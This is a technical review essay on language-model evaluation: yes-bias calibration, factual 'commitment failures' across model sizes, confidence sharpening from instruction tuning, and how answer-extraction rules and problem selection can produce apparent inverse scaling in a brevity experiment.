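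No cut-off can fix this. The best one puts every question on the same side and scores 50%, and Villuri and colleagues got about 50% after fitting one. Reversing the ranking would raise the AUC to 0.97, but a researcher needs some questions with known answers to discover that the ranking needs reversing. Villuri and colleagues conclude that the model still works out whether the conclusion follows but connects the result to the wrong letter.

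*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to this explanation. In the study, four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters judged whether one text followed from another, and only the meaning of the answers changed. The average AUC of the answers was 0.864 with ordinary Yes and No, 0.767 when B meant yes and A meant no, and about 0.51 when "No" or "False" meant that the text followed.

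To see whether the models had lost the distinction, Jang and colleagues compared hidden states for the same texts under different instructions. The differences lay mostly in a few directions, typically about eight. After they removed these directions from a linear classifier, its AUC was 0.858 with both reversed words, almost as high as with ordinary labels. The hidden states still contained the distinction, but the models had failed to map it to an answer. Their result of 0.767 for B and A suggests that the near-total reversal in the 4B model is not typical of letter labels.

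### Five ways to correct the constant YES

Villuri and colleagues tried several repairs on the 0.6B model's logic questions.

| Method | What it requires | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.0% |
| Content-free calibration | Margins for placeholder text | 55.9% |
| Fitted cut-off | Other questions with known answers | 81.0% |
| Median-centring | Many margins and the share of valid conclusions | 81.0% |
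| Four worked examples | Four solved questions in the prompt | 81.4% |
| Extended reasoning | Up to 2,048 tokens of written text | 90.2% |

The fitted cut-off stayed within about 0.02 of 2.93 whichever proof structure the researchers held out. Median-centring puts the cut-off at the median margin. It needs no answer key but depends on knowing that half the conclusions are valid. On a test where 90% of conclusions were valid, it could score at most 60%, while a model that always answered YES would score 90%.

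Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) introduced content-free calibration in *Calibrate Before Use*. They found that GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, favoured answers that were frequent in the prompt, near its end, or common in the model's training text. These biases usually caused a simple shift in the output. In one test on film reviews, raising the probability required for a "Positive" answer from 0.50 to 0.68 gave 94% accuracy.

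Zhao and colleagues estimated the shift without known answers by replacing the review with "N/A". An unbiased model would give each answer 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. They divided each answer's probability by its probability for the placeholder. With two options, this moves the cut-off for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%. The method raised average accuracy by up to 30 points on some tasks, but the gain depended on the placeholder. On one version of the film review test, accuracy rose from 66.5% to 69.1% with "the" and to 79.4% with "the man."

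On the logic questions, changing the placeholder moved the estimated cut-off by two standard deviations. Under the normal assumption, an accuracy of 55.9% corresponds to a cut-off about one and a half standard deviations from the right place. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) offer a likely reason in *Batch Calibration*. When a task compares two texts and the prompt has "N/A" in place of both, a model may treat the second as following from the first. Its scores then partly reflect that inference, which makes them a poor guide to its general lean towards one answer. Zhou and colleagues instead average the model's scores over real questions, which is close to median-centring.

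Of the four repairs at or below 81.4%, only worked examples change what the model writes. Villuri and colleagues took the examples from two proof structures and tested on the other 28. The offset fell from +4.64 to +0.01, while the AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893, so the examples worked mainly by centering the margins. They also reordered the margins somewhat, since the rank correlation between the margins with and without examples was 0.79.

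Other examples might not centre the margins as well. When Zhao and colleagues reversed the order of two examples, GPT-3's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 51.3%. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports sets of examples that reduced accuracy to 0%. In one case, adding a corrective example just before the question restored accuracy to 100%, but adding the same example at the start had no effect. Examples can also improve a poor ranking. Laubrock asked models whether people or AI had written short chat messages. Providing 16 labelled examples raised the sensitivity of the Gemma 3 4B base model from −0.21 to 0.48, which is equivalent to raising AUC from about 0.44 to 0.63.

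Extended reasoning reaches 90.2% accuracy, about the same as the probe's 89.8%. It must do more than move the cut-off, because no cut-off on the original margins gets much above 81%.

### Base models and the limits of the evidence

Results from the base models suggest that the constant YES does not come from training on human preferences, even though such training can reward agreeable answers. Before any such training, the 0.6B model already answered YES almost every time, with an offset of +2.6 and a margin AUC of 0.91. The 4B base model had an offset of −0.2 and an accuracy of 91.4%.

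Later training may still have increased the offset from +2.6 to +4.6. The base and instruction-tuned models received different prompt formats, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. When Villuri and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned 0.6B model the base model's prompt, its margin AUC fell to 0.60, so the test didn't settle whether later training increased the offset. Further training has had mixed effects in other experiments. Bhatt and Ivanova found that instruction-tuned models generally spread their answers more evenly than base models. Laubrock found that further training corrected the answers to negated statements in OLMo 2 and Apertus but made judgments about AI authorship worse on average.

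Villuri and colleagues describe the offset as a property of small models that disappears with scale. The evidence is thin, because they compared base models at only two sizes from one family. The 4B model's margins were also well centred only for some wordings, including the main prompt, and its large swings in accuracy across prompts came mostly from changes in its offset.

Some of the 81% may also require no deduction, since a simple measure of word overlap between conclusion and premises has an AUC of 0.759, which would allow about 69% accuracy under the normal assumption. The questions are all synthetic and in English. Villuri and colleagues moved the cut-off only after the model had produced its margins and did not change the hidden states, so their experiments don't identify which part of the network produces the lean towards YES.

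## Wrong factual answers when the right one was probable

A badly placed cut-off can explain most of a model's errors on yes/no questions, which have only two possible answers, but a question about the name of a cathedral has thousands, and the right one may have several accepted wordings. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) examines how probable the right answer was when a model got such a question wrong. In Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, accuracy rose with size, but so did the share of errors in which the model had given the right answer a fairly high probability. Yeom and colleagues conclude that larger models fail more often on facts they have learned. The number of such errors does rise as the models grow, but the rate falls.

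### Probability summed over several wordings

Each model answered 3,000 short questions from two public collections, TriviaQA and NQ-Open, under greedy decoding. Both collections list accepted forms of each answer, known as aliases. Yeom and colleagues marked a response right if it contained any of them.

To measure how probable the right answer was, the researchers wrote each of its aliases in six ways, varying the capitalization and whether a space came first. They took the first token of each version, which usually gave 12 to 20 different tokens per question, and added up the probabilities that the model assigned to these tokens at the step where it began its answer. For instruction-tuned models, this was normally the first token of the response. A commitment failure is a wrong answer for which the total probability was at least 0.2.

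In one example, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model assigned probabilities of 0.244 to "Saint", 0.115 to "St" and 0.131 to "C", each of which starts an accepted name, for a total of 0.490. Yeom and colleagues give a total of 0.501, which presumably includes rarer forms. Greedy decoding picks the most probable single token, which was "Mos", the start of "Moscow", at 0.312. Random sampling at a temperature of 1 would have picked one of the three right tokens about half the time.

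Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. One of their example questions is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with "Whirlpool bath" and "Puddle" among the options. A language model may give much of its probability to "Bathtub", a good answer that isn't an option. This leaves less for "Whirlpool bath", so "Puddle" may end up more probable. Their remedy works like the placeholder method of Zhao and colleagues, with a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:" in place of the question. It raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on one set of common-sense questions from 61.0% to 66.7%.

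Holtzman and colleagues expected that splitting probability among wordings would lower accuracy less in free text than in multiple choice, because any valid wording of a free-text answer counts as right. The cathedral example shows that greedy decoding can still pick a wrong answer when several right wordings split the probability.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when this competition between wordings can affect the answer. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. All other wordings share the remaining 0.10, so even if they all meant "puddle", its total would be 0.45, still below "whirlpool bath". In the cathedral example, "Mos" is 0.068 more probable than "Saint", and other tokens total 0.444, so the split between wordings can decide the answer. When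 instruction-tuned models saw the options and two worked examples, they found that competition could have changed at most 5% of answers. The models in the factual tests saw no options, so this limit doesn't apply to them.

### Errors and available answers at nine sizes

The table gives the results for the instruction-tuned models. An answer is "available" if its first tokens had a total probability of at least 0.2, whether or not the model then answered correctly. The last column follows from Yeom and colleagues' counts, though they do not calculate it.

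| Model | Accuracy | Errors | Commitment failures | Share of errors | Failures per available answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 8.3% | 2,751 | 453 | 16% | 69% (453/655) |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 11.0% | 2,671 | 466 | 17% | 62% (466/746) |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 24.6% | 2,262 | 589 | 26% | 46% (589/1,292) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 29.4% | 2,117 | 667 | 32% | 44% (667/1,507) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 36.4% | 1,908 | 777 | 41% | 43% (777/1,821) |
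| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.8% | 2,559 | 401 | 16% | 50% (401/804) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.4% | 2,054 | 577 | 28% | 39% (577/1,481) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.8% | 2,018 | 657 | 33% | 41% (657/1,598) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.7% | 1,659 | 780 | 47% | 38% (780/2,068) |

Accuracy rises at every step in both families, so this is not inverse scaling, but the mix of errors changes. From the smallest Qwen model to the largest, errors where the right answer had a total probability below 0.2 fell from 2,298 to 1,131, while commitment failures rose from 453 to 777. In Llama, the low-probability errors fell from 2,158 to 879 and commitment failures rose from 401 to 780. Commitment failures also grew as a share of errors at cut-offs of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4.

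When the right answer was available, the failure rate fell with model size from 69% to 43% in Qwen and from 50% to 38% in Llama, though it rose slightly between the 3B and 8B Llama models. The larger models still failed on more of these questions in total, because they had the right answer available far more often (1,821 questions against 655 in Qwen).

A simpler version of the calculation assumes that every correctly answered question was available. It gives rates of 65% and 42% for the smallest and largest Qwen models, and 48% and 37% for the smallest and largest Llama models. The assumption holds for 840 of the 9B model's 883 correct answers, which had a total of at least 0.2, but for only 202 of the 0.8B model's 249.

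The 0.2 cut-off is also low, since we should expect a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 to be wrong most of the time. Yeom and colleagues break down the 9B model's results by the size of the total, and combining their subgroups gives these error rates.

| Total probability on right first tokens | Questions | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 252 | 190 | 75% |
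| 0.4 to 0.6 | 212 | 125 | 59% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 203 | 90 | 44% |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 840 | 262 | 31% |

The error rates in the first two rows are not much above what the probabilities imply. The last row, which accounts for 262 of the 667 commitment failures, is more surprising, because a total probability of at least 0.8 should mean an error rate of at most 20%. Wrong first tokens can hardly explain these failures. A wrong token could have a probability of at most 0.2, so it would be the most probable token only if the right answer's probability were split almost evenly over several tokens. Nearly all of these responses must have started with an accepted first token and then gone wrong, or been right in a wording that the scorer missed.

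### Adam Smith and Adam Levine

Across the nine instruction-tuned models, 4,230 of the 5,367 commitment failures, or 79%, began with an accepted first token. Yeom and colleagues call these multi-token divergences. In their example, the right answer is Adam Smith and the model writes Adam Levine. The measure counts the whole probability of "Adam" towards Adam Smith, although other people have that first name. If "Adam" has a probability of 0.6 and "Smith" has a probability of 0.1 after it, the model gives "Adam Smith" a probability of only 0.06, but the measure records 0.6.

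A shared first token is therefore weak evidence that the model knew the answer. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't distinguish belief in the right answer from probability placed on a first token that several names share. The cathedral example has the same weakness, since "Saint" could also begin "Saint Petersburg" and "C" could begin many other answers.

Yeom and colleagues also checked whether the second token still matched an accepted answer. It did in 44% of the divergences in the 0.8B Qwen model and 77% in the 72B model, and in 59% and 83% for the smallest and largest Llama models. In these cases the two largest models had almost no uncertainty about the second token. Yeom and colleagues take this to mean that the models had already settled on a whole, wrong phrase.

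Their examples don't quite fit this explanation. They include "George Washington Carver" for George Washington and "New York Times" for New York. The scoring rule would count both responses as right because they contain the accepted answer. The responses marked wrong must start like an accepted answer and then differ from it. Some may name the wrong person or place, but a response such as "Saint Basil Church" could be a right answer whose wording isn't on the list of accepted answers. Yeom and colleagues report no human check of these responses, so we don't know how common each kind is.

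The other 21% of commitment failures, which Yeom and colleagues call first-token selection failures, are a cleaner test because the first token matched no accepted form. As models grew, these failures rose as a share of all errors, from 2.9% to 6.0% in Qwen and from 3.3% to 10.2% in Llama. As a share of cases where the right answer was available, however, they fell from 12.4% to 6.3% in Qwen. In Llama, they rose from 10.4% at 1B to 11.1% at 8B, then fell to 8.2% at 70B. The largest models were therefore not the most likely in either family to begin with the wrong token when the right one was available.

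*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that models fail to produce facts they have learned. Earlier researchers had looked for such unexpressed knowledge with probes, but this study scored whole answers and used only what the models wrote. It drew 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it when given the original passage up to where the fact appeared. It counted the fact as known if the model could also answer four separate questions about it without the passage. Two of the four reversed the direction, for example by asking which band played its first concert at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis played its first concert.

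Calderon and colleagues found a similar change in the mix of errors. The share of facts that were not encoded fell from 85% in the 1B version of Google's Gemma 3 to 23% in the 27B version. When a model answered without written reasoning, the share of facts it had encoded but did not know was up to 40%. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded after one success but as known only if the model succeeds on all four questions.

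The models could recognise many answers that they failed to write. In free text, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reversed ones. In multiple choice, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models tested. Written reasoning, in models designed for it, recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly.

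### Split probability and strong wrong answers

Yeom and colleagues divide the first-token selection failures into two types. In fragmentation, the right answer's probability is split across several wordings, as with Saint Basil's Cathedral. In a wrong-attractor failure, almost all of the right answer's probability is on one wording, but a single wrong token is more probable. This would happen if "Saint" had a probability of 0.30, the other accepted tokens had almost none, and "Mos" had 0.50.

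Two ratios help separate them. The first is the share of the right answer's probability that belongs to its most probable token. The second is the wrong token's probability divided by the right answer's total probability. For the cathedral, they are 0.244/0.490 = 0.50 and 0.312/0.490 = 0.64. The table gives the median of each ratio and the wrong token's average probability.

| Model | Largest right token's share | Wrong token / right total | Wrong token's probability |
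|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.8B, base | 0.74 | 1.08 | 0.27 |
| Qwen 72B, base | 0.76 | 1.11 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 0.8B, instruction-tuned | 0.84 | 1.13 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 72B, instruction-tuned | 1.00 | 1.65 | 0.57 |
| Llama 1B, base | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| Llama 70B, base | 0.81 | 1.13 | 0.33 |
| Llama 1B, instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 1.13 | 0.33 |
| Llama 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.99 | 1.45 | 0.49 |

In the large instruction-tuned models, the right answer's probability is already on one token, so there is little left to merge. Even in the small ones, the second ratio is above 1 in more than half of the failures, which means the wrong token was more probable than all the accepted first tokens combined. Adding up the wordings would not have changed the result in those cases. It would have in the cathedral example, but that example is not typical.

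Yeom and colleagues tested a decoding rule that groups similar tokens before choosing. It corrected 2.4% of the first-token selection failures in the instruction-tuned Llama 70B (about four questions) and 1.8% in Qwen 72B (about two). In the base versions, it corrected 5.7% (about twelve) and 6.7% (about eight). A rule that treated "Saint" and "C" as the start of the same name might do better, but using it would require knowing the possible answers.

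They also report that, in the 9B model, the right answer's most probable token averaged 0.26 in these failures and 0.78 in correct responses. They present this in the abstract as evidence that correct answers concentrate their probability while wrong ones disperse it. But a token that is less probable than another can't have a probability above 0.5, so much of the difference comes from how the cases were selected. The right answer's total probability also differed greatly, at about 0.26 in the failures and 0.79 in correct responses. In the failures, one token typically had about 98% of the right answer's probability, so almost none was spread over other wordings.

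### What instruction tuning changes

The last column of the table is the main evidence for what Yeom and colleagues call sharpening. In instruction-tuned models, the wrong token's average probability rises with size, from 0.31 to 0.57 in Qwen and from 0.33 to 0.49 in Llama. In base models it stays near 0.30. Yeom and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning combined with scale makes models more decisive, whether they are right or wrong.

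Other researchers have found the same general effect with different measures. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) calculates a branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. Instruction tuning and related training reduced it by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response. In the paper's Llama comparisons, this training had a larger effect than model size. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% but increased calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13.1%.

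However, sharpening alone does not change a greedy answer or add errors, because the most probable token stays the same. If we halve the temperature in the cathedral example and ignore the less probable tokens, "Mos" rises from 0.31 to 0.52 and "Saint" from 0.24 to 0.32. "Saint" goes from 0.50 to 0.66 of the right tokens' total probability, and the ratio of the probability of "Mos" to that total rises from 0.64 to 1.08. These figures all move in the direction that Yeom and colleagues found in large instruction-tuned models, but "Mos" was already the greedy choice, so the model makes the same error with more confidence.

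Commitment failures also rise with size in base models. In the Llama base models, they made up 18% of errors at 1B, 27% at 3B and 8B, and 40% at 70B, compared with 47% in the instruction-tuned 70B model. In Qwen 72B, the base version's share was slightly higher, at 42% against 41%. The gap between base and instruction-tuned models depends on the cut-off. At 0.4, the instruction-tuned Llama 70B has the higher share, 37% against 20%, but at 0.1 the base model does, 56% against 54%. The instruction-tuned model's share changes less because its sharper probabilities leave fewer right answers with middling totals.

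When the right answer was available, again with a cut-off of 0.2, the base versions of the two largest models failed to give it slightly more often than the instruction-tuned versions (41% against 38% for Llama 70B and 46% against 43% for Qwen 72B). The Llama 8B base model failed less often than its instruction-tuned version (38% against 41%). These small, mixed differences give little reason to think that instruction tuning makes a model worse at giving an available answer.

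The smaller Qwen base models add almost nothing to the comparison. The 2B, 4B and 9B versions scored only 1% to 3%, well below the Llama 1B base model's 13.1%. They tended to begin with blank lines, but Yeom and colleagues measured the right answer's probability at the first step, before the answer began. This probably explains the models' low rates of commitment failure, between 0.4% and 2%.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, avoided the problem of shared first tokens by sampling 50 full responses to each question and grouping them by meaning. They used the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence. When base models answered directly, their confidence matched their accuracy well at all sizes, including on TriviaQA. Instruction-tuned models were often overconfident. But calibration error did not clearly rise or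 fall with model accuracy, beyond the limits that accuracy itself imposes. These results support the idea that instruction tuning affects confidence, but not that the effect grows with a model's ability.

A model can also be confidently wrong when it knows the right answer. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) found this by testing knowledge and certainty separately. A confident error therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the right answer.

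### Accepted answers, compressed models and mixed generations

The list of accepted answers affects both measured accuracy and the number of commitment failures. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, give the example of a question about an earlier name for Beijing. The list accepted "Peking" but not "Jicheng", which is also right. If a model gave "Peking" a probability of 0.3 and then wrote "Jicheng", Yeom and colleagues would record a commitment failure, even though the model had answered correctly.

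Such omissions can be common. On 301 questions from NQ-Open, Kamalloo and colleagues found that InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned model from OpenAI, scored 12.6% under exact match and 71.4% when people judged the answers. With worked examples in the prompt, the scores were 33.9% and 75.8%. Yeom and colleagues used a more lenient rule that accepts a listed answer anywhere in the response, so it should miss fewer right answers. But the difference between the two prompts shows that the number missed depends on how a model phrases its answers, which may change with model size.

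Longer lists of accepted answers help, especially on TriviaQA. *What's in a Name?* (2021) reports that adding alternative names improved scores more on TriviaQA than on two other collections, because 93% of its answers are names of people, places and other entities. Yeom and colleagues used TriviaQA's aliases, but for NQ-Open they had only the answers in the collection itself. Using a language model as the judge would not remove the need for human checks. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) tests text matching and seven such judges on 900 answers, and finds that these methods agree with a person much less than two people agree with each other.

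In the Qwen series, the step from 9B to 72B also changes the model generation, from Qwen3.5 for the four smaller models to the older Qwen2.5 for the 72B model. The smaller models may also have been run with 4-bit quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits and can reduce accuracy. Yeom and colleagues say in their main text that they used it, but their section on computing resources lists 16-bit precision for models of every size. The Llama series also mixes versions, with Llama 3.2 at 1B and 3B and Llama 3.1 at 8B and 70B.

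Both trends remain within Qwen3.5, a single model generation. From the 0.8B model to the 9B model, commitment failures rose from 16% to 32% of errors, while failures per available answer fell from 69% to 44%.

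## Long answers, missing answers and the brevity experiment

A factual question can be answered in a few words, but a model solving a word problem may write several paragraphs before giving its answer. In 2026, a researcher ran a brevity experiment to test whether this extra text makes large models score lower than small ones. Small models beat large ones on 115 (7.7%) of 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. Asking for brief answers to these 115 problems raised the large models' accuracy from 40.2% to 66.5%. The researcher concludes that large models can solve the problems but get them wrong because they write too much. However, asking for brevity also made the answers easier for a program to find, and the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from this.

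### The 115 problems and the three prompts

The researcher tested 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. The problems came from GSM8K (school arithmetic in words), BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) and three multiple-choice tests, ARC-Easy (school science), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics exams). A problem counted as inverse scaling if the small models' average accuracy on it was more than 5 points above the large models' average. Large models led by more than 5 points on 48.1% of the problems. On the 115 inverse scaling problems, the small models led by 28.4 points on average.

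Seven of the models, three small (0.5B to 3B) and four large (32B to 405B), then answered the 115 problems under three prompts. For multiple choice, the control prompt gave the question followed by "Answer:". The brief prompt asked for the letter and one sentence of explanation, and the answer-only prompt asked for the letter alone. On GSM8K, the brief prompt set a 50-word limit. The small models' scores in the table are calculated from the reported gaps.

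| Prompt | Large models | Small models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 40.2% | 84.4% | 44.2 points |
| Brief | 66.5% | 81.3% | 14.8 points |
| Answer only | 61.7% | – | – |

The brief prompt cut the large models' median response by 60%, from 197 tokens to 78. The small models' responses became only 15% shorter.

On GSM8K and MMLU-STEM, the brief prompt put the large models ahead of the small ones by 7.7 to 15.9 points. But only 13 of the 115 problems come from GSM8K and 11 from MMLU-STEM, and one problem in 13 is equal to 7.7 points. If the difference between large and small models varied from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 40 points, its standard error would be about 11 points on GSM8K and 12 on MMLU-STEM, so neither lead would be much more than one standard error.

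The gain was smallest on BoolQ, though still statistically significant. The researcher's interval for the improvement is 2 to 14 points on BoolQ, compared with 43 to 63 on ARC-Easy. BoolQ is also the only benchmark whose control prompt already specified the form of the answer, limiting it to "Yes" or "No". BoolQ's brief prompt allowed more text because it also asked for a reason.

### Errors that accumulate over a long answer

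The researcher's explanation is that every extra step gives a model another chance to make a mistake, which later steps then build on. If each step is right 98% of the time and no error is corrected, a ten-step answer is right 82% of the time and a thirty-step answer 55%. This calculation is pessimistic about long answers, because a model may correct mistakes when it checks its work, and skipping steps may cause other mistakes.

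Some of the evidence fits. The models that shortened their answers most also gained the most accuracy. The researcher read 100 of the large models' failures and classed 76% of those on GSM8K and 82% of those on BoolQ as elaborate but wrong reasoning, compared with 41% to 52% on the three multiple-choice tests.

The response lengths fit this explanation less well. If long answers caused the failures, responses should be longer on the inverse problems than on the others, but the difference was statistically significant only on BoolQ, where the averages were 121 and 104 tokens. On GSM8K, one of the two benchmarks where brevity reversed the order, responses to inverse problems were about nine tokens shorter. The printed statistics are also unreliable. All five intervals for the length differences are exactly 20 tokens wide, although the benchmarks have very different numbers of inverse problems.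 For MMLU-STEM, the interval runs from 18.8 to 38.8 tokens, which excludes zero, but the p-value of 0.056 implies that a 95% interval should include it.

The answer-only prompt, which allowed no reasoning, gained 21.5 points, compared with 26.3 for the brief prompt. The researcher takes the 4.8-point difference as a sign that a little reasoning helps and a lot does harm. But both prompts also specified the answer's format.

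Other work only partly supports the length explanation. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) compares models that answer questions about images. A model that wrote about 60 tokens per response was no more accurate than one that wrote about 30, and written reasoning helped less as models grew. The extra words did not improve accuracy, but this does not show that they caused errors. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) concludes that needless length is not an inherent result of scale. Large models can still be long-winded, but their training may be the cause. The researcher who ran the brevity experiment suspects it is, because human raters tend to reward thorough answers.

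### What the brief prompts changed besides length

For the multiple-choice tests, the scoring program looked for a phrase such as "The answer is (A)", then for a single letter in the last sentence. If it found neither, it marked the response wrong. The brief and answer-only prompts asked for the letter, but the control prompt did not, so a model that answered the control prompt with the wording of the right option could get no credit, just as the 8B model got none for the 113 responses that contained neither YES nor NO. The printed rule for single letters covers only A to D, although CommonsenseQA has a fifth option, E.

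On GSM8K, the main pattern accepts digits that directly follow "answer is", "equals" or an equals sign. It misses "the answer is $18" because of the dollar sign, and it takes only the 1 from "= 1,200". If a model writes "6 × 3 = 18, and 18 − 4 = 14", a program that stops at the first match returns 18 instead of 14, so each extra line of working before the result adds another chance of picking the wrong number. A second rule, which takes the last number after a concluding phrase, may recover some of these answers.

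Finally, output stopped at 512 tokens, and the program scored any response cut off before its conclusion as wrong. A response's length is therefore linked to how easily the program can read its answer. Longer responses are more likely to hit the limit and to contain misleading numbers or letters, and the prompts that shortened responses also specified their form.

Unreadable answers alone could account for the whole gain. Suppose every answer to the brief prompt was readable, and the large models were right on 66.5% of their readable answers under both prompts. A control accuracy of 40.2% would then mean that about 60% of the control answers were readable (40.2/66.5). An unreadable share of 40% is high, but some large models have had a higher share on other tests.

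### From text to option letter

To extract answers from responses to multiple-choice tests, Molfese and colleagues used a program that tries 18 patterns in order, starting with "Answer: A" and ending with looser ones such as the word "is" followed by a letter. The program takes the letter from the first pattern that matches and compares it with the answer key. If no pattern matches, the answer is missing.

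In one of their examples, a model's response about deserts ends with "The most probable answer may be C." A person reads this as C, but none of the patterns matches it. The looser patterns can also match too early. The program would extract A from the invented response "My first guess is A but C fits better".

Molfese and colleagues compared the patterns with human readers on 1,000 responses. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and reaches 100 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 97.9 when the prompt required the form "Answer: [label]", 90.7 when it set no format, and 84.3 when it asked for reasoning first. Their output limit was 512 tokens, as in the brevity experiment. Ten of the 250 responses with reasoning reached the limit without a usable answer, compared with none of the 250 in the required format.

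These differences can reverse a ranking. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, Phi-4-mini (3.8B) scored 80.2% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.0% when the patterns extracted the answers. When a language model trained for extraction was used on the same responses, the scores were 80.4% and 85.2%. With the required format, the Qwen model led by more than four points under both methods. The larger model therefore lost its lead because of the extraction rule, though the two models come from different families, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

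### Extraction losses within one family

In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) compare models within the same family. They asked 36 instruction-tuned models to end each response with "Final answer:" and the answer, then scored the responses both by pattern matching and with a language model as judge. The judge agreed with people on 97.5% of the 3,212 responses that people checked.

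On GSM8K, pattern matching lowered Llama-3 8B's measured accuracy by 0.5 points and Llama-3 70B's by 24.1. Almost all of the 70B model's loss came from responses in which the program found no final answer. The 70B model would need a true lead of more than 23.6 points to stay ahead of the 8B model under pattern matching. On MATH, a set of harder problems, the program found no answer in 92.1% of the 70B model's responses, so its pattern-matched accuracy can't have been above 7.9%. That accuracy was 73.1 points lower than the judge's figure, which must therefore have been at least 73.1%.

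Qwen3 instead lost points on multiple-choice tests because the program failed to match its answers to the right letter, though it nearly always found text after "Final answer:". The loss grew from 3.2 points at 4B to 7.0 at 8B, 19.3 at 14B and 23.8 at 32B. On ARC-Easy, which the brevity experiment also used, the 32B model lost 13.0 points and the 4B model lost none. Extra formatting can cause such matching failures. On a mathematics test, for example, the scorer rejected a Falcon model's correct answer, 45, because it was inside typesetting commands.

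Smaller models sometimes lose more points than larger ones. The smallest Qwen3 model, at 0.6B, lost 20.8 points on multiple choice, and Llama-3 8B lost 23.3, compared with 1.1 for the 70B model. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that larger models generally make fewer formatting errors. Extraction can therefore create inverse scaling in one family and exaggerate normal scaling in another, so results for one set of models don't reliably predict results for another.

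A more flexible program can avoid much of the problem. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) describes one for GSM8K that looks for the answer in several marked forms and, if it finds none, takes the last standalone number. It failed to find an answer in fewer than 0.1% of responses. However, if a response stops halfway, the program may take an intermediate result as the answer.

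### Responses that stop before the answer

No extraction rule can recover an answer that the model never wrote. Before scoring each response in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, Yang and Hou (2026) recorded why it had ended. Their limit was 2,048 tokens, four times the limit in the brevity experiment. Given the same MATH problems, Qwen models reached the limit without a final answer in 49 of 450 responses, and DeepSeek models did so in 5 of 300. None of the 750 responses to ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, ended this way.

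When Yang and Hou raised the limit to 8,192 tokens for the DeepSeek models, all five missing answers appeared. Three were right and two were wrong, so counting every truncated response as correct would overstate accuracy. The lighter model had two of the missing answers and the stronger one had three, so these data don't suggest that truncation becomes more common in stronger models.

In the brevity experiment, truncation probably mattered most on GSM8K, where models write out their working. The large models' median response was 197 tokens, well below the limit, so at least half of their responses finished. If any of those were wrong or unreadable, truncation wasn't the cause.

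### The check on 200 responses

The researcher checked 200 randomly chosen responses by hand and found that the program had extracted the answer correctly in 197 of them (98.5%). The 95% interval for the error rate reaches only about 4%, so a high error rate across all responses is unlikely.

But the disputed responses are a small part of the total. The 31 models gave 31 × 1,485 = 46,035 responses to the full set. If there were 11 large models, as reported in the methods, they gave 11 × 115 = 1,265 responses to the inverse problems, or 2.7% of the total. A random sample of 200 would include five or six of these. If extraction had failed on half of them and worked everywhere else, the overall error rate would be 1.4%, almost exactly the rate found in the check.

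Extraction errors are also likely to be more common than average among these responses, because the researcher chose problems on which large models had scored badly, and extraction errors can lower scores. The check may also have missed truncation. If a response stops before its conclusion and the program reports no answer, there is no extraction error, but the model gets no credit for a problem it might have solved.

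### Problems chosen by their outcome

Choosing problems because small models did better on them produces some inverse scaling by chance. Suppose each small model has a 65% chance of solving any given problem and each large model has an 80% chance, independently of the others. With 10 small models and 11 large ones, the small models will still be more than 5 points ahead on about 18% of the problems. On those problems, the small models average about 80% and the large ones 67%.

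If a new prompt changes only which problems each model gets right by chance, the small models fall back to 65% on the selected problems and the large ones rise to 80%. The order reverses, although the new prompt is no better than the old one. Greedy decoding doesn't prevent this, because a change of wording can change the most probable answer without making the model more accurate.

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole result. In the example, the small models lose 15 points and the large ones gain 13, but in the experiment the small models lost only about 3 and the large ones gained 26. The brief prompt seems to have helped the large models in particular. Testing a neutral rewording of the control prompt would have shown how much of the gain came from selection.

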